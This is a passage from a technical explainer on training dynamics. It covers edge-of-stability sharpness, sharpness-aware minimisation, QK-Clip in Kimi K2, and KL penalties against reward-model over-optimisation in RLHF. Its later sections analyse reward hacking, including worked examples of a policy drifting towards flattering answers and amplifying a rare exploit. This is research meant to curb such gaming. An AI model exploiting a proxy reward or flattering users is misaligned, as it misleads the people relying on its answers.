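Each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta h$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

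$$h<\frac{2}{\eta}$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 the limit is 200. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9 and a curvature of 210 gives −1.1. In both cases the weight overshoots the minimum at every step.

| Steps | Error at curvature 190 | Error at curvature 210 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the sharpest direction determines whether training is stable. The two-weight regression had a sharpness of 10, well below the limit of 40 for its learning rate of 0.05. With a learning rate above 0.2, the steep weight would have diverged.

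Momentum changes the limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives it as $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ for the standard form of momentum, where $\beta$ is the momentum strength and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the common value $\beta = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 380.

### Training at the edge of stability

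The derivation assumes constant curvature, but in a real network the curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on the whole training set and so has no sampling noise. They found that the curvature usually doesn't stay safely below the limit, even with a sensible learning rate.

One experiment used a small network with two hidden layers, 5,000 CIFAR10 images and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the quadratic model predicts. After about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss spike, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above. Cohen and colleagues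 named this regime the edge of stability and found it in a wide range of networks and tasks.

They cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again, stopping near the new limit of 300. This showed that the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down. When they trained a larger image network called VGG with almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Staying below the limit throughout that run would have required a learning rate under 0.0009, which would make training far too slow to be practical.

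Why sharpness tends to rise is still unknown. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple function that shows the same behaviour, and proves why training on it ends with a sharpness just below the limit set by the learning rate.

What keeps the sharpness from rising further is better understood. The loss can be pictured as a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. If the sharpness at some point along the valley is $S$, weights at a distance $x$ to either side of the valley floor have a loss $\frac12Sx^2$ higher than on the floor. Moving along the valley to where $S$ is smaller reduces this extra loss, whichever side the weights are on. As the weights bounce between the walls, their movements across the valley cancel, but their small movements towards its less steep parts add up.

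Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) turn this into an equation for the average path in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. When only one direction has reached the limit, the path follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. The second term is a penalty on sharpness that nobody put into the loss. Its strength follows from the observation that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$. The swings must be just large enough to cancel the rise in sharpness that the loss gradient would otherwise cause:

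$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}$$

The penalty that the learning rate places on sharpness adjusts itself throughout training and disappears if the sharpness falls below the limit without it, whereas the strength of an L2 penalty is chosen in advance.

The derivation is informal, but its predictions were accurate. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR10, the equation stayed close to the real path of the weights over thousands of steps, while the usual smooth approximation to gradient descent drifted away once training reached the limit. A more general version covers several sharp directions at once. Another covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and shows that the optimiser's oscillations steer it towards regions where it can take larger steps.

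All of this concerns full-batch training, and Cohen and colleagues leave the small-batch case open. With small batches, sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, though larger learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower.

The learning rate is therefore an implicit regulariser, since it rules out solutions above a certain sharpness. The 2021 experiments do not show that the remaining solutions generalise better, and Andriushchenko and colleagues' results suggest that whether they do depends on the task.

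### The gradient penalty hidden in finite steps

The learning rate also has a milder effect well below the stability limit. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2021 that gradient descent with a small but finite step approximately follows a smooth downhill path on a slightly different loss:

$$\tilde L=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

To see where the quarter comes from, compare one step with a smooth path that lasts equally long. The step moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$. A smooth path on $\tilde L$ keeps turning as the gradient changes, and to second order in $\eta$ it moves them by

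$$-\eta\nabla\tilde L+\frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L$$

The two agree if $\nabla\tilde L=\nabla L+\frac{\eta}{2}H\nabla L$. The gradient of $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ is $2H\nabla L$, so the extra term is the gradient of $\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. This effect, called implicit gradient regularisation, steers training away from steep regions. Near a minimum, the slopes are steep where the curvature is high.

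At a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 10, one step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.9. A smooth path multiplies it by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified loss, which is much closer. At a curvature of 190, the step multiplies the error by −0.9, but the smooth path on the modified loss multiplies it by +0.025. A smooth path can approach the minimum but never cross it, so the approximation breaks down when training starts to oscillate across it. In Cohen and colleagues' 2024 tests, the modified loss tracked gradient descent slightly better in the stable phase but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and the smooth path arises.

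The penalty is also zero at every exact minimum, sharp or flat, because the gradient there is zero. It can influence which minimum training approaches but cannot move the weights from one exact minimum to another. This matters less with small batches, because the gradients of individual batches usually aren't zero at a minimum of the full loss. Smith and colleagues derived a corresponding penalty for small batches, also in 2021.

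A stronger penalty has to be explicit. Adding $\frac{c}{2}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ to the loss adds $cH\nabla L$ to its gradient. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has a billion billion entries, far too many to compute. But only its product with the gradient is needed, and two gradient evaluations are enough to estimate that:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights $w$.
2. Move the weights a short way uphill, to $w+\varepsilon g$, and compute the gradient $g'$ there on the same batch.
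3. Estimate $Hg$ as $(g'-g)/\varepsilon$.
4. Return to $w$ and take a step against $g+c\,(g'-g)/\varepsilon$.

In the regression, $g$ is (10, 0.1) at the point 1 unit from the best fit along each weight. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the gradient at the uphill point, $g'$, is (11, 0.1001), and the estimate is (100, 0.01), which is exact because the loss is quadratic. The penalty multiplies each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, so it acts almost entirely on the steep weight.

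Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to try to keep language models from exploiting a proxy reward. Their formula gives the difference in step 3 as the gradient of $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, but the difference is half that gradient, so a given setting applies half the penalty that the notation implies.

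### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If $c$ equals $\varepsilon$ in step 4, the terms in $g$ cancel and the update uses only $g'$, the gradient at the uphill point. This is nearly the method that Foret and colleagues proposed as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM looks for weights where the loss is low throughout a small neighbourhood:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L(w+\epsilon)$$

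Finding the worst point in the neighbourhood exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ on a batch.
2. Move the weights uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $w+\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$.
3. Compute the gradient $g'$ there on the same batch.
4. Return to $w$ and make the ordinary update with $g'$ in place of $g$.

The highest loss within distance $\rho$ of an exact minimum exceeds the loss at the minimum by about $\frac12\rho^2S$. With $\rho=0.05$, this increase is 0.0025 at the setting (1, 1) of the one-unit network and 0.125 at (10, 0.1). SAM in this form therefore pushes the weights towards (1, 1), although both settings compute the same function, so part of its effect can be just to rescale weights. Adaptive versions avoid this by scaling the neighbourhood to the size of each weight.

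The second gradient roughly doubles the computation in every step. In image classifiers SAM typically improves accuracy, as Zhang and Louis note, and Chen, Hsieh and Gong reported in 2022 that it helps vision transformers in particular, because ordinary training leaves them at very sharp minima. These gains are weak evidence that flatness improves accuracy, because a method that lowers sharpness may help for another reason. They are therefore compatible with the weak correlation between sharpness and test error. Theoretical work suggests that SAM reduces the trace of the Hessian when each batch is a single example and its largest eigenvalue when the batch is the whole training set.

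Recent work on language models uses flatness for a different purpose, to reduce forgetting during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues (2025) reported that, beyond a certain point, longer pretraining made models worse after fine-tuning even though their pretraining loss kept falling. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether SAM reduces this problem. Fine-tuning moves the weights by a vector $\Delta$, and to second order the pretraining loss then rises by $\frac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, which is half the squared distance times the curvature in that direction. A flatter model should therefore forget less when its weights move equally far.

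The experiments used models with 20 to 150 million parameters, pretrained with either AdamW or SAM and each fine-tuned on five data sets. In the main comparison, a 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. When both versions had reached the same loss on the code, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for the version pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 for the one pretrained with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with the length of pretraining. It also held when the models had the same pretraining loss, so SAM was not just slowing training down.

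SAM models usually had a similar or slightly worse loss before fine-tuning. A developer who compared only pretraining loss would have rejected them, and would also have rejected the stronger weight decay in Han and colleagues' experiments.

SAM also reduced the damage from quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In models trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the pretraining loss by 0.14 after training with AdamW and by 0.08 after training with SAM. This follows from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument that weights in a flat region need less precision.

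Changing the learning rate had similar effects without extra computation. Higher peak rates made models more robust, even above the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss, and so did a shorter final phase of decreasing rates. Pretraining loss was lowest when this phase took up 20% of training, but 5%, the shortest that Watts and colleagues tried, gave the best trade-off between learning the code and forgetting. The stability limit could explain these results, because lowering the rate raises the limit and lets the sharpness grow. The evidence for this is indirect, as the limit comes from full-batch training and these models were trained with small batches.

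Because the final phase matters so much, Watts and colleagues also tried using SAM only in that phase. In a small model, this kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation instead of 100%. They then used it for a further 50 billion tokens of training on OLMo-2-1B, a billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the resulting model's average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary recipe. It lost 31% less benchmark performance than the ordinary model when fine-tuned on one set of mathematics problems, 22% less on another and 35% less on instruction-following data, but there was no improvement with texts about music. With 4-bit quantisation, it lost 40% less.

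Measurements on the small models support the curvature explanation. SAM lowered the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning, and the loss rose less for this reason rather than because fine-tuning moved the weights a shorter distance. The second-order formula usually overestimated the rise, so it worked better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

These comparisons held the fine-tuning loss equal, so the flatter models learned the new data just as well, and they kept more of what they already knew. Flatness in the pretraining loss did not stop a model from fitting a new objective, and there is no reason to expect it to stop one from fitting a flawed reward. It might preserve other abilities while the model learns to exploit the reward. Watts and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and quantisation, not reinforcement learning.

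## Clipping and norm limits in a trillion-parameter training run

A learning rate that is too high for the curvature of the loss can make training diverge, but a large run can also become unstable after thousands of steps of steady progress. The usual sign is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss. Some spikes fade quickly, but others leave lasting damage or end in divergence, and engineers then usually return to an earlier saved copy of the model and retrain from there.

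In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts language model with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which process each token. Each training step used 67 million tokens, so going back 1,000 steps after a loss spike would have meant repeating 67 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the run. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), records no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens and attributes this to a rule that limits certain weights in the attention layers.

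### How attention can cause a loss spike

An attention layer has several heads, and each head computes how much every token draws on the tokens before it. The head multiplies a token's vector by one weight matrix to get a query, and multiplies each earlier token's vector by another matrix to get a key. The attention logit for a pair of tokens is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its logit.

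Large logits make attention weights very sensitive to small percentage changes in the logits. If a head gives two tokens logits of 4.00 and 3.98, their weights are 50.5% and 49.5%, and raising the second logit by 1% swaps them, a change of only one percentage point each. With logits of 400 and 398, the weights are 88% and 12%, and the same 1% increase swaps those. An ordinary update can then change the layer's output abruptly, which can produce very large gradients and a loss spike.

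Large logits are not always harmful. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used model, had logits of about 4,800 before fine-tuning, which changed the maximum by no more than 1%. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other causes of instability, including biased rounding errors in fast attention code.

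### What gradient clipping can and cannot prevent

Gradient clipping sets a maximum norm $c$ for the gradient $g$. If the gradient's norm exceeds $c$, clipping multiplies the gradient by $c/\lVert g\rVert$, which shortens it without changing its direction. For example, a gradient of (3, 4) has norm 5, so clipping it to norm 1 multiplies it by 0.2 and gives (0.6, 0.8). With the same limit, a gradient of norm 0.8 is unchanged.

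Gradient clipping limits the damage from one unusual batch. But attention logits usually become large because weights grow a little at each of many thousands of steps, and clipping cannot stop that growth when every gradient stays under the limit.

Clipping also has less effect with optimisers that rescale the gradient themselves. If clipping multiplied every gradient by 0.2, Adam and Muon would make nearly the same updates as they would without it. Clipping an occasional large gradient still helps, because it reduces that batch's share of the optimiser's running averages.

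### Muon and growing logits

Moonshot trained K2 with Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm. Muon adds up recent gradients into a matrix $M$, then replaces $M$ with a matrix $O$ that has the same directions but singular values all equal to 1. It approximates $O$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

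A small example shows the difference from Adam:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

$M$ has singular values 4 and 2. Muon turns it into the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, so the update acts equally in both directions. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its absolute value, which gives a matrix of four ones. That matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so the update acts in only one direction.

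Moonshot also applies weight decay and multiplies $O$ by $0.2\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$ for a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. This scaling moves a typical weight by about 0.2 times the learning rate, similar to an AdamW step. *Muon 在大语言模型训练中的可扩展性研究* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese version of the report on Moonshot's earlier model Moonlight, estimates that Muon is about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. Other developers have since adopted Muon. DeepSeek-V4 uses a factor of 0.18 instead of 0.2, according to *MeqMuon* (2026), and Muon is the main optimiser in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

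Muon's drawback is that attention logits grow more often than under AdamW. When Moonshot trained a model with 53 billion parameters using plain Muon, its largest logit passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. The K2 team hypothesises that an update acting in every direction is more likely to line up with a direction the weight matrix already stretches, and so to increase that stretching. Logits depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so doubling the norm of both matrices can quadruple the logits.

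The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Moonlight's singular values were more evenly spread when it was trained with Muon than with Adam. Logits can also explode with Adam. In kexue.fm's *QK-Clip*, Jianlin Su of the K2 team writes that he and his colleagues found this in DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with Adam.

### How QK-Clip works

Su describes several remedies that failed first. Stronger weight decay across the whole model cost too much performance, and stronger decay or a lower learning rate on the query and key weights alone did not work. Capping the logits just before the softmax hid the problem, because the uncapped values kept growing. The team then used the largest logit itself as the signal for shrinking the weights:

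1. While processing a batch, record the largest logit $S$ in each head.
2. Make the usual Muon update, including weight decay.
3. If $S$ is above a threshold $\tau$, compute $\gamma=\tau/S$. Otherwise leave the head alone.
4. Multiply that head's query and key matrices by $\sqrt\gamma$ each.

With a logit of 400 and a threshold of 100, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5. Halving both matrices divides the logit by four, to 100. The limit is approximate, because $S$ comes from the batch just processed and the next batch may contain a pair of tokens that produces a larger logit.

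The rule needs one adjustment for K2, whose heads share part of their keys. Shrinking the shared part would affect every head, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full $\gamma$.

An earlier version shrank all the heads in a layer whenever one exceeded the threshold. Only a few heads per layer had growing logits, and repeated shrinking could have driven the others towards zero.

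### The record of the run

K2's training used a QK-Clip threshold of 100 and a weight decay of 0.1. Attention logits reached the threshold after about 7,000 steps. During the first 70,000 steps, roughly 500 of the 3,904 attention heads (12.7%) triggered the clip at least once. The largest logits then fell below 100 in every head, and QK-Clip had no effect for the rest of the roughly 220,000-step run.

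Moonshot also trained two models with 3 billion parameters, one with plain Muon and one with QK-Clip at a threshold of 30. Their loss curves were nearly identical, and the clip caused no statistically significant drop in performance on later tests. This is reasonable evidence that the clip does little harm, but it gives no sign that the clip improves a model when training would have been stable anyway.

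The evidence that QK-Clip prevented spikes in K2 is weaker, because nobody trained a second K2 without it. The 53-billion-parameter run shows that logits can explode at that scale, but Moonshot did not publish a matching run with QK-Clip.

Later work from other groups partly supports QK-Clip. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that it eliminated loss spikes in a vision model for driving. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model trained with QK-Clip at the same threshold as K2, except that the threshold was raised to 200 for long texts. But in *Musec* (2026), which proposes a rival method, small models with QK-Clip still oscillated at a high learning rate, and two of the three sizes failed to converge at the highest rate tested. QK-Clip limits only the query and key weights, so it leaves other sources of instability in place.

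### The norm limit from weight decay

Weight decay already limits how large a matrix can become under Muon. Consider the simplest version, in which each update $O$ has spectral norm at most 1:

$$W_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,W-\eta\,O$$

The spectral norm of a sum is at most the sum of the spectral norms. As long as $\eta\lambda$ is at most 1, therefore,

$$\lVert W_{\text{new}}\rVert\le(1-\eta\lambda)\lVert W\rVert+\eta$$

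If $\lVert W\rVert$ is at most $1/\lambda$, the right-hand side is at most

$$\frac{1-\eta\lambda}{\lambda}+\eta=\frac1\lambda$$

A matrix that starts within the limit stays within it. With a decay of 0.1, the limit is 10. At that norm and a learning rate of 0.001, decay removes 0.001 from the norm and the update can add at most 0.001. If a matrix starts above the limit, its excess shrinks by at least the fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step. Unlike the equilibrium length under weight decay, this bound holds without any assumption about gradient noise.

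Chen, Li and Liu (2025) show in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with weight decay in effect minimises the loss subject to this limit. Under suitable assumptions, including a learning rate that shrinks over time, training converges to points that satisfy the standard conditions for a constrained minimum. The L2 penalty in the two-weight regression shrank every coefficient, whereas decay under Muon leaves a minimum inside the limit unchanged and prevents training from reaching one outside it.

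K2's limits are looser because of the factor applied to $O$. For a matrix whose longer side is 7,168 (the width of K2's internal vectors), the factor is about 17 and the limit is about 169.

Even a limit of 10 on the norms of the query and key matrices would not keep logits small. A normalised vector with 7,168 entries of typical size 1 has length about 85, so at that limit an ordinary head with $d=128$ could still produce a logit of about 63,000. Weight decay is also slow. At K2's peak learning rate of 0.0002, its time scale of $1/\eta\lambda$ is 50,000 steps.

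That time scale fits Su's suggestion on kexue.fm that weight decay eventually lowers the logits if training stays stable long enough. In Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, the largest logit peaked at about 120 and then fell without clipping.

Weight decay still matters for Muon. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) notes that spectral norms drift upwards without it, and traces the drift to the weight matrices' rows growing longer. The paper's optimiser controls the row lengths separately, which stops the drift and makes the choice of weight decay less important.

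### Normalising queries and keys

A more common way to limit logits is QK-Norm, which rescales every query and key to length $\sqrt d$ before taking their dot product. A logit then cannot exceed $d/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$, or about 11 for $d=128$, before any trainable scale vectors are applied. QK-Norm becomes part of the network and acts at every step, whereas QK-Clip changes only the weights, and only when a logit is too large.

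Moonshot could not use full QK-Norm, which normalises the complete keys. To save memory, K2's form of attention never computes those keys when the model generates text. Normalising only the available parts controlled the logits but gave very poor results on long texts.

QK-Norm can also fail if it normalises all the heads in a layer together, because it then fixes only their combined size, and one head can account for most of it. With 32 heads, a single head's queries and keys could each be up to $\sqrt{32}$ times their normal length, making its logits up to 32 times as large. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of failure under Muon, in which a few heads dominated, logits kept growing, and the gradient norm eventually spiked. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

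The trainable scales can also weaken the limit, which may be why *DriveZero* measured a largest logit of 5,125 with QK-Norm. With QK-Clip and a threshold of 1,000, the largest logit was 995. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed the model's outputs by an average of 0.004 with QK-Clip, compared with 0.032 with QK-Norm.

### Training at a fixed norm

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 fix the norm of each weight matrix from the start. One is Hyperball, which *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces as an addition to any optimiser. It keeps each matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, at its initial value $R$. Hyperball scales each update to length $\eta R$, applies it, and rescales the resulting matrix to norm $R$. The learning rate $\eta$ then roughly sets the angle by which each update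 turns the matrix, which weight decay controls only indirectly.

Fixing a weight matrix's norm need not restrict what the network can compute, because the scale vector of a preceding normalisation layer can compensate. In that case, any improvement must come from how training moves through parameter space.

Wen and colleagues found that, for models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need about 10% more tokens to reach the same loss as Muon with weight decay, and 20 to 30% more to match Muon with Hyperball. With Hyperball, the best learning rate also varied less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 across depths from 4 to 512 layers, compared with 3 to 4 for the optimisers with weight decay. That could reduce the cost of tuning large models.

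Other comparisons suggest a smaller benefit. An 8-billion-parameter model trained using Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, but the runs differed in optimiser as well as norm control, and the researchers chose the settings for both by hand. On a public benchmark for small models, Muon's loss after 3,325 steps was 3.2790 with tuned weight decay and 3.2782 with Hyperball.

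A fixed Frobenius norm also does not guarantee small logits. A random 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at Hyperball's starting scale has a Frobenius norm of about 32 and a spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, of about 2. Training could concentrate the matrix's norm in one direction, which would raise the spectral norm up to sixteenfold without changing the Frobenius norm. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) fixes the spectral norm instead, though computing it exactly takes much more computation. Most of Wen and colleagues' models also used QK-Norm.

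Fixed-norm training can therefore give a somewhat better model for the same number of tokens, but the evidence for QK-Clip suggests only that it helps prevent training failures. QK-Clip probably improved K2's final quality only indirectly, by letting Moonshot use Muon at a scale where the attention logits might otherwise have made training fail.

None of these limits depends on whether the training objective is the right one. Moonshot also used Muon for K2's reinforcement learning, in which K2 scored some of its own answers. Moonshot changed the scoring rules to discourage reward hacking, for example by forbidding answers that open with praise for the user. It acknowledges that the rules may also favour answers that sound more certain than they should.

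## Reward models optimised too far: the KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty is the best-known regulariser against a flawed reward. It limits how far a language model's outputs drift from those of an earlier version. The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model learns from the scores of a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

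### From preferences to a reward

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example answers. This gives the starting policy.
2. Sample two responses from the policy for each of many prompts, and ask people which one they prefer.
3. Train a reward model on these choices. It is usually another language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score $R$.
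4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model.

Step 3 assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_0\text{ preferred to }y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_0)-R(y_1))}}$$

People should prefer a response 73% of the time if it scores 1 point more than the alternative, and 95% of the time if it scores 3 points more. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

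In step 4, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities.

The people in step 2 judged responses from the starting policy. As step 4 goes on, the policy's responses become less like those, and the reward model has to score kinds of text that weren't in its training data, so the quality of its score as a proxy reward is unknown.

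### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the starting policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a short one and a long one, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If the new policy gives the long one 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2$, or 0.37 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If it always gives the long one, the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Swapping the two policies in the 90% case gives 0.51 nats, so the divergence is not symmetric. It is infinite if the new policy ever gives a response that the reference policy never gives.

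For real text, the logarithm is a sum over tokens, so small differences add up. A policy that differs by 0.02 nats per token differs by 10 nats over a 500-token response.

The KL penalty replaces the score of each response by

$$R(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength. Averaged over the policy's responses, this is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

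### The best policy under a KL penalty

The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a simple formula. Define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R(x)$ and substituting it into the average penalised reward gives

$$\sum_x\pi(x)\Big[R(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

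The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives an accurate answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the accurate answer 1 and the flattering one 2.

| $\beta$ | Flattering answers | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
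| no training | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

If people would actually prefer the accurate answer, each row is worse than the one above it. The formula contains the proxy reward and the reference probabilities but not the true reward, so here the penalty limits how far the policy moves without changing its direction.

How strongly the KL penalty limits the amplification of rare responses depends steeply on its coefficient, $\beta$. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that when rewards are 0 or 1, the penalised optimum can't make any output more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. That factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. If the only response with reward 1 is an exploit that the reference policy produces once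 in a million attempts, the optimal policy uses it 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. On this reading, the penalty mainly preserves a varied distribution of text. Without it, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and treat it as a separate problem from a wrong reward. They also argue that RLHF succeeds mostly because of the penalty, since reinforcement learning tends to degenerate without it, while other methods that move a model towards a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning.

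Even under the Bayesian reading, a reward model that overrates flattery supplies false evidence, and the posterior correctly updates on it. Korbak and colleagues accept that policies can exploit a reward model's errors, but they do not explain why the average proxy reward in RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for $\pi^*$ partly explains this. If scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the optimal policy's average score exceeds the reference policy's by exactly $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$.

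### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because detecting a small decline takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained by RLHF. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score, which served as the true reward.

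They optimised the policy either with PPO, without a KL penalty, or with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy's weights unchanged.

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ has an exact formula if no two responses tie. Let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

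$$\log n+(n-1)\Big(-\frac1n\Big)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=1{,}000$ this is $6.908-0.999$, or about 5.9 nats. Best-of-4 gives 0.64 nats, best-of-64 gives 3.2, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples and a small proxy, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and with 30,000 samples the top answer was a pothole and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

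Averaged over many prompts, the results followed smooth curves. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method, the gold score was close to

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\quad\text{for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning}$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$ the condition is $a-2bd=0$, and for reinforcement learning it is $a-b\log d-b=0$.

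| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

A policy optimised by best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain in gold score when its KL divergence reaches four times the value at which the score peaks. For a policy optimised by reinforcement learning, the multiple is 7.4. For example, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and returns to zero at 25 nats.

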